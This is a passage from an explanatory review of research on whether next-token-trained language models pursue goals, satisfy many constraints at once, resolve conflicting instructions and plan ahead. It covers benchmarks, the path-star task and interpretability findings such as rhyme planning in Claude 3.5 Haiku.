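A model can predict what a caring daughter would write without caring about anybody's mother, just as an actor can play a miser without wanting money. Andreas claims only that models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, and that in those contexts they have goals in the sense that a robot's route-planning software does.

How much this matters depends on the task. A family that wants help thinking through a decision may be well served by a convincing imitation of an experienced social worker, because most of the job is weighing the considerations in writing. But a model that imitates an aim keeps to it only as long as the text supports it. GPT-3 became less truthful when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, whereas a person who wanted to tell the truth would presumably have kept trying. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes prediction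 from steering and says that reinforcement learning adds steering. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still finish it differently, because its developers trained it not to swear. Avoiding swear words is at least a tendency that persists across prompts. The same page suggests that pure prediction would probably also produce some steering eventually, such as the model directing its own attention to the most useful parts of a problem, but it offers no experiment on this.

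Working out what someone wants also doesn't settle what to do when their aims conflict. After two sentences, the forum predictor assigns a probability of 0.56 to the writer caring about both safety and independence. That probability doesn't measure how many falls are worth risking to keep a garden. If 30 per cent of such writers recommend a care home, an accurate predictor will recommend one 30 per cent of the time, which matches what people write but is a strange way to advise a family.

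Which aim takes over can also depend on chance. Andreas notes that a model starts generating text without a particular speaker fixed, and that each token drawn adds information about the speaker. In the example, if the model draws a recommendation of a care home, the probability of a purely safety-minded writer rises from 0.17 to 0.34, which affects the rest of the post. On another run, the same opening might lead to an argument for staying at home.

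A defender of prediction can reply that people also write down how they resolved such conflicts. They explain that a fall would end her independence anyway, or that she understands the risk and the choice is hers. A model that has learned to predict these explanations could use them in its own chain of thought. The argument from writers supports this possibility, but experiments are needed to measure how well models do it. Nearly all of these experiments use models with further training, since a base model given a list of instructions may just add to the list.

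### How fully models pursue a stated goal

Before asking about several goals, it is worth knowing how well models pursue one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to measure this separately from ability, because a model can fail at a task without any lack of effort. They define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

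where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

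To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors on that test in a simulation to calculate how tall a tower it should have been able to build.

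The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all had been through further training. Most did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and carried on without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

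These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result has two possible explanations. The models may pursue a stated goal with only partial effort, or they may be balancing it against goals from their training, such as keeping answers short and finishing promptly, which the researchers mention as a possibility. In the second case, the low score would itself be a result of several goals. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt.

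*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) added tasks with more than one goal. The agent, which reasons before it acts, did well when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. However, features of the environment that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. The agent seems to have found it easier to choose a means to a goal than to recognise which goals mattered.

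### Why many constraints are hard to meet together

Even a reliable model will often fail when it has to meet many constraints at once. If it meets each of ten constraints 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With twenty constraints, the probability of meeting them all falls to 0.36. To meet all of ten constraints 90 per cent of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99 per cent of the time.

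One instruction that a model often fails to follow can lower its overall success rate as much as adding more instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, a model with further training, followed instructions given one at a time. It included required keywords 98 per cent of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95 per cent, used bullet points correctly 88 per cent and always added a title, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. If these rates were independent and stayed the same in combination, GPT-4o would follow all five instructions about 60 per cent of the time, and the sentence count would account for most of the failures.

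Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models with further training to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500. The best model included 68 per cent of the words when the list had 500. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest fell sharply early on. Models mostly left words out rather than using the wrong form. When the list had around 150 to 200 words, they were also more likely to miss words near the end.

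Those scores are now out of date. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Three of the old models scored about the same as before, but newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words even when given 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst of the new models, leaving out nearly half the words when given 2,000.

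Models still often fail to meet several constraints at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models, all with further training, on prompts with one to twelve constraints of 36 kinds. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". When given seven constraints, GPT-5.5 met all seven less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

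The two tests score different things. Arize counts the share of required words included, so a report with 99 per cent of 5,000 words scores nearly perfectly although about 50 are missing. Vasileva counts a reply as a success only if it meets every constraint. The constraints differ too. A model meets a requirement to include a word as soon as it writes that word, but it can break a limit on word length with any word, so it has to apply the limit until the end. In Vasileva's results, as she added more constraints, compliance fell fastest for those that need continual attention, while including required words was among the most robust. Many of the aims in an ill-structured problem need continual attention, such as "respect her wishes", which an adviser can't satisfy by mentioning her wishes once.

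Vasileva also found that particular constraints mostly don't interfere with each other. Failures were only weakly correlated, and the clearest exceptions had simple causes, such as a wrong number of sentences breaking two rules that both depended on the sentence count. She concludes that the chance of meeting all the constraints is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each.

Multiplication explains the steep decline, but multiplying the overall average gives far too low an estimate. With eight constraints, the models met each one 41 per cent of the time on average. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 per cent, but the models met all eight constraints 5.7 per cent of the time. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and the strong models presumably account for most of the complete successes.

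She then tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and correct its own work helped a little, and allowed GPT-5.5 to handle about one more constraint. Giving a model five attempts instead of one allowed it to handle one or two more constraints. That was about two fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Some of the failures were also due to the test conditions, since Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it could write up to 16,384 tokens rather than 4,096.

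Constraints from real applications are harder to check than constraints on letters and paragraphs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of them. One, AgentIF, takes its instructions from working AI agents, and the best model tested followed every instruction in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. Some tests use another language model as the judge, which can be misleading. *When Instructions Multiply* gave models ten instructions, and a judge model passed 66 per cent of the replies while a program passed 21 per cent.

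The arithmetic of constraints applies only when every requirement is pass or fail. A family may, for example, accept a care home slightly further away than they wanted if it costs less. Trading goals off can therefore be easier than meeting a long list of requirements, but someone has to judge which gains make up for which losses.

### Trade-offs and conflicts

A benchmark for trade-offs has to measure more than the number of successes. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an AI agent tries to improve a language model in several subjects at once and receives a separate score for each. It also learns which versions of the model are "non-dominated", meaning that no other version is at least as good in every subject and better in at least one. In the same sense, a care home is dominated if it is more expensive and less safe than another and no better in any other way, so a family can rule it out. The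 family needs to judge which goals matter more only when choosing among the remaining options.

Models sometimes give up one goal for another without any sign of having decided to. When Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked for business reports that included 500 listed words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens per report, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. The reports were too incoherent to pass as plausible business documents. Grok 3's reports were about as short but remained coherent, so length can't fully explain the incoherence. Kutomanov describes a more extreme case from another test, where a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 per cent.

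In one of Arize's tests, GPT-5.5 replied that it could not include 4,000 exact terms and also write a coherent report within the available space. Arize counted this as a failure, which makes sense in a test of how many words a model can include, but identifying the conflict might deserve some credit in a test of multi-goal reasoning.

Games can test trade-offs over many steps. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) had models compete in a game of auctions, secret offers and bluffing that lasts 50 to 60 turns. Money spent to win one animal isn't available for the next, and paying a lot just to stop an opponent is sometimes worthwhile. Over 242 games, two simple hand-written programs outperformed most of the seven language models. The models bid too much, bid against themselves and started trades with no money left. But the study used inexpensive models, so the result is weak evidence about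 the strongest ones. It also doesn't show whether the models weighed their goals badly or lost track of how much money they had.

Evidence suggests that when a model can follow only one of two conflicting instructions, their position strongly affects which one it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 1,080 scenarios with contradictory instructions to 14 open-weight models that had received further training. When the two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 per cent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one between 23 and 63 per cent of the time. At most 2.9 per cent of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, whereas a person who found "reply in French" and "reply in German" in the same message would probably ask which was correct.

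Vasileva found similarly consistent preferences with instructions that can't be followed together, such as including the word "telephone" and avoiding the letter "e". On constraints of this type, the models included the required word 73 per cent of the time and never avoided the letter instead, and all 15 models showed the same preference. But avoiding a common letter is harder than including a word, so the models may have followed the easier instruction rather than the more important one.

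Developers can train models to prioritize goals better. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples in which two whole tasks conflicted, rather than two details of one task, with labels showing which task had priority. The models became better at sticking to the higher-priority task in all ten categories of conflict tested, with little effect on their performance on ordinary tasks. However, they learned to apply a ranking that people had supplied, which is different from deciding whether a doctor's advice should override a mother's refusal.

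Models show some order of priority on questions about values without being given one. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), earlier studies found structured priorities, but these depended on how researchers asked. For example, a model's priorities could shift between multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. This fits the idea that models infer priorities partly from the kind of text they are writing, although people's stated preferences also vary with the wording of a question. A family that asks a model the same question in two different ways might get different advice about what matters most.

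### Choosing new goals

Few experiments let a model choose its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a task from cognitive science in which participants decide what to try to learn. It compared people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. All five models had been through further training after pretraining.

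People explored gradually and differed in what they pursued. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were very similar. Centaur also behaved differently from people, even though its developers trained it specifically to predict human choices.

Keeping to one solution can be sensible if the task rewards it, so differing from people isn't necessarily a fault. But it would be a problem in a decision like the family's. If a model settles on "find a safe care home" as soon as the falls are mentioned, its advice about care homes may be excellent but leave out whether she wants to live in one. The experimenters had also set the possible goals in advance, so participants only had to choose among them. It is harder to notice that her friends matter when the task doesn't mention them.

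## Failures that have been traced to next-token training

In 2023 LeCun turned the worry about accumulating errors into a short argument that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries this risk independently, and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

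$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of making an answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training lowers this error rate, but halving it only doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of success. LeCun concluded that the solution was a model that doesn't write token by token. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still saw the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

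### Do errors really accumulate?

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra of the error-compounding argument but questions its assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

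If a model can correct its errors, a longer calculation need not make it much less likely to be right. For example, if a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, corrects itself with probability 0.1 at each step, it will be on the right track about 91 per cent of the time, however long the calculation. This helps only if a late correction counts. In a chain of thought, a model can write "no, that's wrong" and still reach the right answer. When it is writing out a phone number, a later correction doesn't help because the wrong digit is already part of the output.

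Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the formula treats all tokens alike. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and context almost determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

According to one cited measurement, only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. That alone doesn't make long answers reliable. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten errors on average, and all of them fall on the 90 tokens that depend on distant context, each of those tokens has an error rate of 11 per cent. The chance of a perfect answer is then about 1 in 40,000, which is lower than if the errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

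The argument therefore also requires that errors on the other tokens become rare or harmless, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a book depended on 20 decisions, and the model got each one right 99 per cent of the time, the book would be correct 82 per cent of the time, whatever its length. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

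They also point out that sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But this method would help even if errors did compound, as long as the wrong answers differed from one another.

An error can also make later errors more likely, because a model that has written something false may go on to write text that agrees with it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which every earlier error adds a little to the risk of error at the current step. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and each earlier error adds 1 percentage point, the risk at the hundredth step is about 2.7 per cent. The paper does not fit these constants to data.

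The formula describes a system that can't correct itself, and how closely a real model resembles one is an empirical question. The formula also assumes that the model has learned to predict each token fairly well.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a task in 2024 in which ordinary training fails before any errors can accumulate. In this task, several chains of numbered points lead out from one central point. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, followed by the number of the central point and the number at the end of one chain. It has to write out the chain that ends there.

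Here is a small example with three arms.

- 7 → 12 → 4 → 31
- 7 → 5 → 28 → 9
- 7 → 16 → 2 → 20

The input lists the nine connections in shuffled order, perhaps starting 28–9, 7–16, 4–31, and then gives the centre, 7, and the goal, 9. The correct answer is 7, 5, 28, 9, which is easy to find by working backwards because only 28 leads to 9, only 5 leads to 28, and 5 is connected to the centre.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each point with the true earlier points in front of it.

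| Point to predict | True points supplied | Connections leading out from the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7–12, 7–5, 7–16 |
| 28 | 7, 5 | 5–28 |
| 9 | 7, 5, 28 | 28–9 |

The model can predict 28 and 9 by looking up the one connection that leads on from the previous point, without working out where the arm ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because three connections lead out from 7. A model that has learned only the cheat gives each of the three a probability of one third, so its loss there is 1.10, while its loss on the other two points is close to zero. When it generates an answer itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it without error, but the arm usually leads to the wrong end.

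The model has difficulty learning the first step from the remaining loss because a partly correct search does not lower that loss. Suppose the search takes five backward steps and the model could perform any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations finds the right arm, and a combination with a single wrong operation does no better than a guess. The later points on the arm could have served as intermediate targets, but the model already predicts them in another way and learns nothing more from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step grows exponentially with the number of steps.

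They tested a small transformer (the usual kind of network for language models) trained from scratch, a copy of GPT-2 Large already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a network with a different design. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. Even after learning the training examples perfectly, the models did no better on the new graphs than choosing an arm at random. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large on arms of five points, counting the centre, along with the results of two repairs.

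| Arms | Random choice | Ordinary training | Reversed answer | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

For the first repair, the model learned to write the answer backwards, as 9, 28, 5, 7. Each step then has only one possible continuation, and looking it up is the right method rather than a cheat. This is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the order of the text matters too, and the training objective can't be the whole cause of the failure.

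Teacherless training replaces the true earlier points with dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole arm from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre. But this objective is much harder to learn. GPT-2 Large failed on graphs with 20 arms and on graphs with two arms of 20 points, and the two models trained from scratch failed on every graph except the simplest, which the small transformer solved.

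Three further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, as they would if they were using the cheat. When the researchers supplied the correct first point, the small transformer made very few mistakes even on arms of 40 points, so accumulating errors were not the problem. When they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first point, it did no better than chance. The first step is therefore hard in itself, and once a model has learned the cheat, the examples that could have made that step learnable no longer help.

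Later papers report the same failure but differ on which repairs work. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also found that ordinary training produced chance-level accuracy. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two forms of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, failed on graphs with five arms of length five. Only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every path right. Results vary partly because some researchers generate new graphs throughout training instead of using the original fixed set of 200,000 examples, which is harder to learn from according to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

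### When ordinary training succeeds

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduces the failure but gives a different account of it. Small transformers could not learn the original task even with only nine points and a constant supply of new graphs. Yet they could learn it after any one of several small changes:

- *Hiding or replacing some of the true earlier points.* If the 5 is hidden, the model can't find 28 by looking up what follows 5.
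- *Naming any point on the arm, and not always its end.* If the question names 28, finding the first point takes one backward step instead of two.
- *Mixing arms of different lengths.*
- *Training on arms that fork and testing on straight ones.*

The second and third changes leave the cheat available, so preventing it isn't essential. Frydenlund argues that all four changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same search, so it can learn to go back one step, then two, and so on, whereas the original task requires the whole search at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a test on a graph shaped like a binary tree, where the cheat is unavailable because the earlier points of the answer do not reveal the next one. With ordinary training, the model began to learn planning, although multi-token prediction still did better.

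These successes are modest. Frydenlund tested graphs with at most five arms, and every method failed as the graphs grew. Naming other points worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions like those of the original experiment, which used a fixed set of examples.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task tests planning. In one variant, models had to list the first and last points of each arm. They could produce a correct first point but usually couldn't identify the last point of the same arm, although following an arm outwards involves no choice. The hard part seems to be tracing a chain through a shuffled list, and Frydenlund advises against using the task to compare methods of planning.

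The path-star task proves that a model can fit plenty of examples perfectly and still not learn the method that produced them. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, but Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same happens with stories. In their example, a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent. The author must have planned this explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model that has just read about the betrayal can predict the explanation fairly easily, and so may never learn to plan one. The same could happen with advice. A social worker may decide on a recommendation first and then choose which facts to put in the opening paragraph. A model could learn to infer the recommendation from those facts without learning how to choose them.

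But nobody has shown that this happens. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that they didn't test very large models and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their most realistic experiment was on adding three-digit numbers. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, but it didn't succeed where ordinary training had failed.

Frydenlund found that training models on more complicated graphs, with forked arms, taught them to solve the simpler ones. This counts against the view, held by some researchers, that a method that fails on a minimal task must also fail on more complex ones. Large models learn from text that contains both short and long problems, and often the same problem at several levels of difficulty, so they may see the easier versions that the path-star task leaves out. Some of these models also show evidence of internal planning. The path-star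 results therefore show how next-token training can fail, but not how often it does so in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Tasks with many right answers

The path-star task has one correct answer, whereas an ill-structured problem may have many acceptable ones, some of which nobody has written down. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could produce new answers that follow a hidden rule. One of its illustrations is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever wrote it presumably thought of "sneakers" before pairing spies with shoes, although the word comes last.

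In a task called sibling discovery, each invented "parent" symbol has a set of "child" symbols, and every training example lists two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But next-token training has the model predict the parent after it has seen both children, which is trivial, so the model has to learn directly which children go together. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but around 250,000 ordered pairs of children with the same parent, so learning the pairs directly needs far more data.

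In a second discovery task, the model must name three points that are all connected to one another in a network it has memorised. In the other two tasks, the model writes a shuffled list of connections that would form a single circle or line if put in order. An answer counts as new only if the way of ordering it is new, not just the labels.

The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that obeyed the rule, did not occur in the training data and did not repeat another output. If 60 of a model's 100 answers are copies of training examples, another 10 break the rule and another 5 are repeats, the model scores 25 per cent.

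Researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, using either ordinary training alone or a mixture of ordinary and teacherless training. The mixture raised scores on all four tasks, and by a factor of nearly five on the two discovery tasks. Models with ordinary training lost most of their marks by copying training examples. Much smaller transformers gained little or nothing from teacherless training. Diffusion models of a similar size to these transformers, which start with every token hidden and fill in the text over several rounds, scored up to five times as high as ordinary ones.

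This failure is milder than the one on the path-star graphs. The ordinary models did learn something, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. The gap also nearly disappeared in a more realistic test, in which larger GPT-2 models summarised news articles. Models with teacherless training wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but the difference was not always noticeable on another.

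Part of the trouble may come from relying on random sampling of each token for variety. Nagarajan and colleagues instead put a meaningless random string before every training example and a new one before every request. The models then produced varied and original answers even when they always chose the most probable token. The researchers do not know why this works, but it may help the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping several open as it writes.

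A family sometimes needs this sort of discovery. If a grandson is looking for cheap lodgings and his grandmother has a spare room and shouldn't be alone at night, someone has to connect the two facts before suggesting that he move in. However, a model can look for such connections in its chain of thought before answering, and the experiments included neither chains of thought nor reinforcement learning. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt, though, that writing out candidates one by one would search efficiently when there are very many.

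### Putting the goal before the steps

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training data but not the network. Their method, Trelawney, copies text from later in an example and inserts it earlier, between two special markers. In the small graph above, the answer 7, 5, 28, 9 might become 7, [28], 5, 28, 9. The model now has to predict 28 before 5. Predicting 28 takes one backward step from 9, and predicting 5 then takes one backward step from 28. The insertion divides the search into single steps, much as Frydenlund's changes do.

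Half of the training examples had insertions. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion weights using ordinary next-token prediction, except that they ignored the loss on the opening marker. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of length five, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent, even when the model answered without stating a goal first. On graphs with two arms of length ten, a model trained with randomly chosen insertions got only 50 per cent right when it answered directly, but 91 per cent when it wrote a goal for itself first.

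In another task, the model had to carry out an algorithm that finds groups of points in a network that can all reach one another. On the largest problems, the model answered 27 per cent correctly after ordinary training. Random insertions raised this to 48 per cent, or to 51 per cent when the model wrote its own goal.

The results on simple children's stories were mixed. When the researchers gave their model a sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose its stories over those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 76.5 per cent of the time. Without such a sentence, GPT-4 chose them only 40 per cent of the time. The training made the model better at reaching a goal it was given, but there is no sign that it helped the model come up with good stories.

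Trelawney is further evidence that the path-star failure comes from the next-token objective combined with the order of the text. Any text that states a plan before carrying it out might have an effect similar to Trelawney's, and developers now include a lot of worked reasoning in mid-training. The failure may therefore matter less for models trained on such text than for models trained only on finished answers.

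### What a chain of thought makes possible

Proofs by mathematicians and computer scientists support the idea that a next-token predictor could carry out a method, but whether training will find that method is a separate question.

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it answers. Writing down intermediate results relaxes this limit. For example, transformers have great difficulty learning to tell directly whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. But a model can also go through the digits one at a time, writing down whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next digit, so every step is easy, however long the string.

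William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in a 2024 paper that transformers can compute more if they write a chain of thought first. Eran Malach had argued in 2023 that the chain of thought matters more than the type of network. His proof used very simple predictors, which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total passes a threshold. They can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently if their training examples have the intermediate steps written out. But *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that Malach's construction allows a different predictor at each step, whereas a language model uses the same network throughout.

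*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) studies artificial languages whose texts have a tree-like structure. It proves that a model with access only to its most recent output can reproduce such a language exactly with exponentially less memory, if it has room for reasoning, than it would need without reasoning.

These theorems refute the claim that writing one token at a time makes complex reasoning impossible. They are less helpful for understanding what a model will learn. Malach's result assumes that the training text contains the right intermediate steps and that they come before the answer. In the path-star task, the training text contains the useful steps (9, 28 and 5), but in the wrong order. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict between the theorems and their own findings, and say it is unclear how anyone could supply the steps for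 a less structured task such as writing a story. People do write down some of their reasons for choosing a care home, but often only after they have decided, and they may leave out considerations they rejected early on.

### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

A model might learn the right method and still be affected by how it was trained. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Their experiments confirmed this for several models of the time. For example, the models were better at reversing a list of words when the result was a likely sequence. They followed up the prediction in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

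A shift cipher shows why this is a fault. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the decoded message is certain, however odd it sounds. Suppose the correct message is "carp home" and a model's decoding favours it over "care home" by 10 to 1, but "care home" is 1,000 times as common in text. A system that combines these two ratios will favour the wrong answer, "care home", by 100 to 1. Combining them would be sensible when reading bad handwriting, where the letters are uncertain.

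The 2024 paper tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than the older models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92 per cent of the messages correctly when the answers were most probable and 47 per cent when they were least probable. It also tended to write more tokens before answering when the correct answer was improbable, on all four tasks where the probability of the answer varied.

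The 2023 paper also found that models did worse on rare versions of common tasks. This effect was much weaker in o1-preview, which scored 100 per cent when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters, a rare one. A difference reappeared on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

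McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model may drift towards probable text as it writes, or it may consider several chains of thought and choose one whose answer looks more plausible. OpenAI had not published enough about o1 to settle the matter. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

The effect might cause more trouble in an ill-structured problem, because the best plan for an unusual family may be one that few people have written about. McCoy and colleagues propose that models could avoid the bias by running a program instead of relying on probabilities, which would work for a cipher but not for most family decisions. Their experiments don't show whether models give worse advice when the best advice is unusual, because every task had a single correct answer.

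## Evidence of planning inside trained models

A model's text rarely shows whether the model planned ahead. Suppose a model receives a line of verse ending in "light" and adds a line ending in "the silent night". It may have settled on "night" before starting the line and chosen the other words to lead up to it. Or it may have written "silent" because the word is common in poems about evenings, and picked "night" only at the end because it fitted and rhymed. Researchers call the second method improvisation. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internal calculations. Wyatt and colleagues' claim that models generate text without committing to an overall plan is about those calculations.

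### Two conditions for latent planning

Latent planning happens in a network's internal calculations, and not in text that the model writes, such as a chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the term only if a model has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on.
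- *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets only the first condition, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" depends on the noun after it, so a model that writes "an" because it represents "accountant" meets both conditions.

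Researchers look for such representations in the activations, the numbers that each layer calculates at each token. In probing, they train a small program to predict something from the activations, such as a rhyme that the model will write several words later. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output becomes more like the first's. In steering, they strengthen or weaken an activation pattern associated with a particular word or sound and see what the model writes instead.

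A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its later numbers, although counting in twos takes no planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions a "breadcrumbs" explanation of such signals, in which the model's calculations for the current word also happen to be useful for later ones.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the difference with children's stories. They gave models a first sentence and asked for a second one that introduced an animal. For one Llama model, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, at predicting which of four animals would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the other story's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of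 the time. The text before the animal also showed little sign of planning. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Rabbit or habit

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model from Anthropic, not a base model, because it had further training. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

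The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It uses 30 million features, patterns that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. They traced how these features influenced each other, and then tested their conclusions by changing the activations of Claude itself. They had expected to find improvisation, but found this sequence instead:

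1. The end of the first line activates features for rhyming sounds such as "it" and "eet".
2. At the newline token, which ends the first line, these activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As the model writes the second line, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features help to produce "rabbit".

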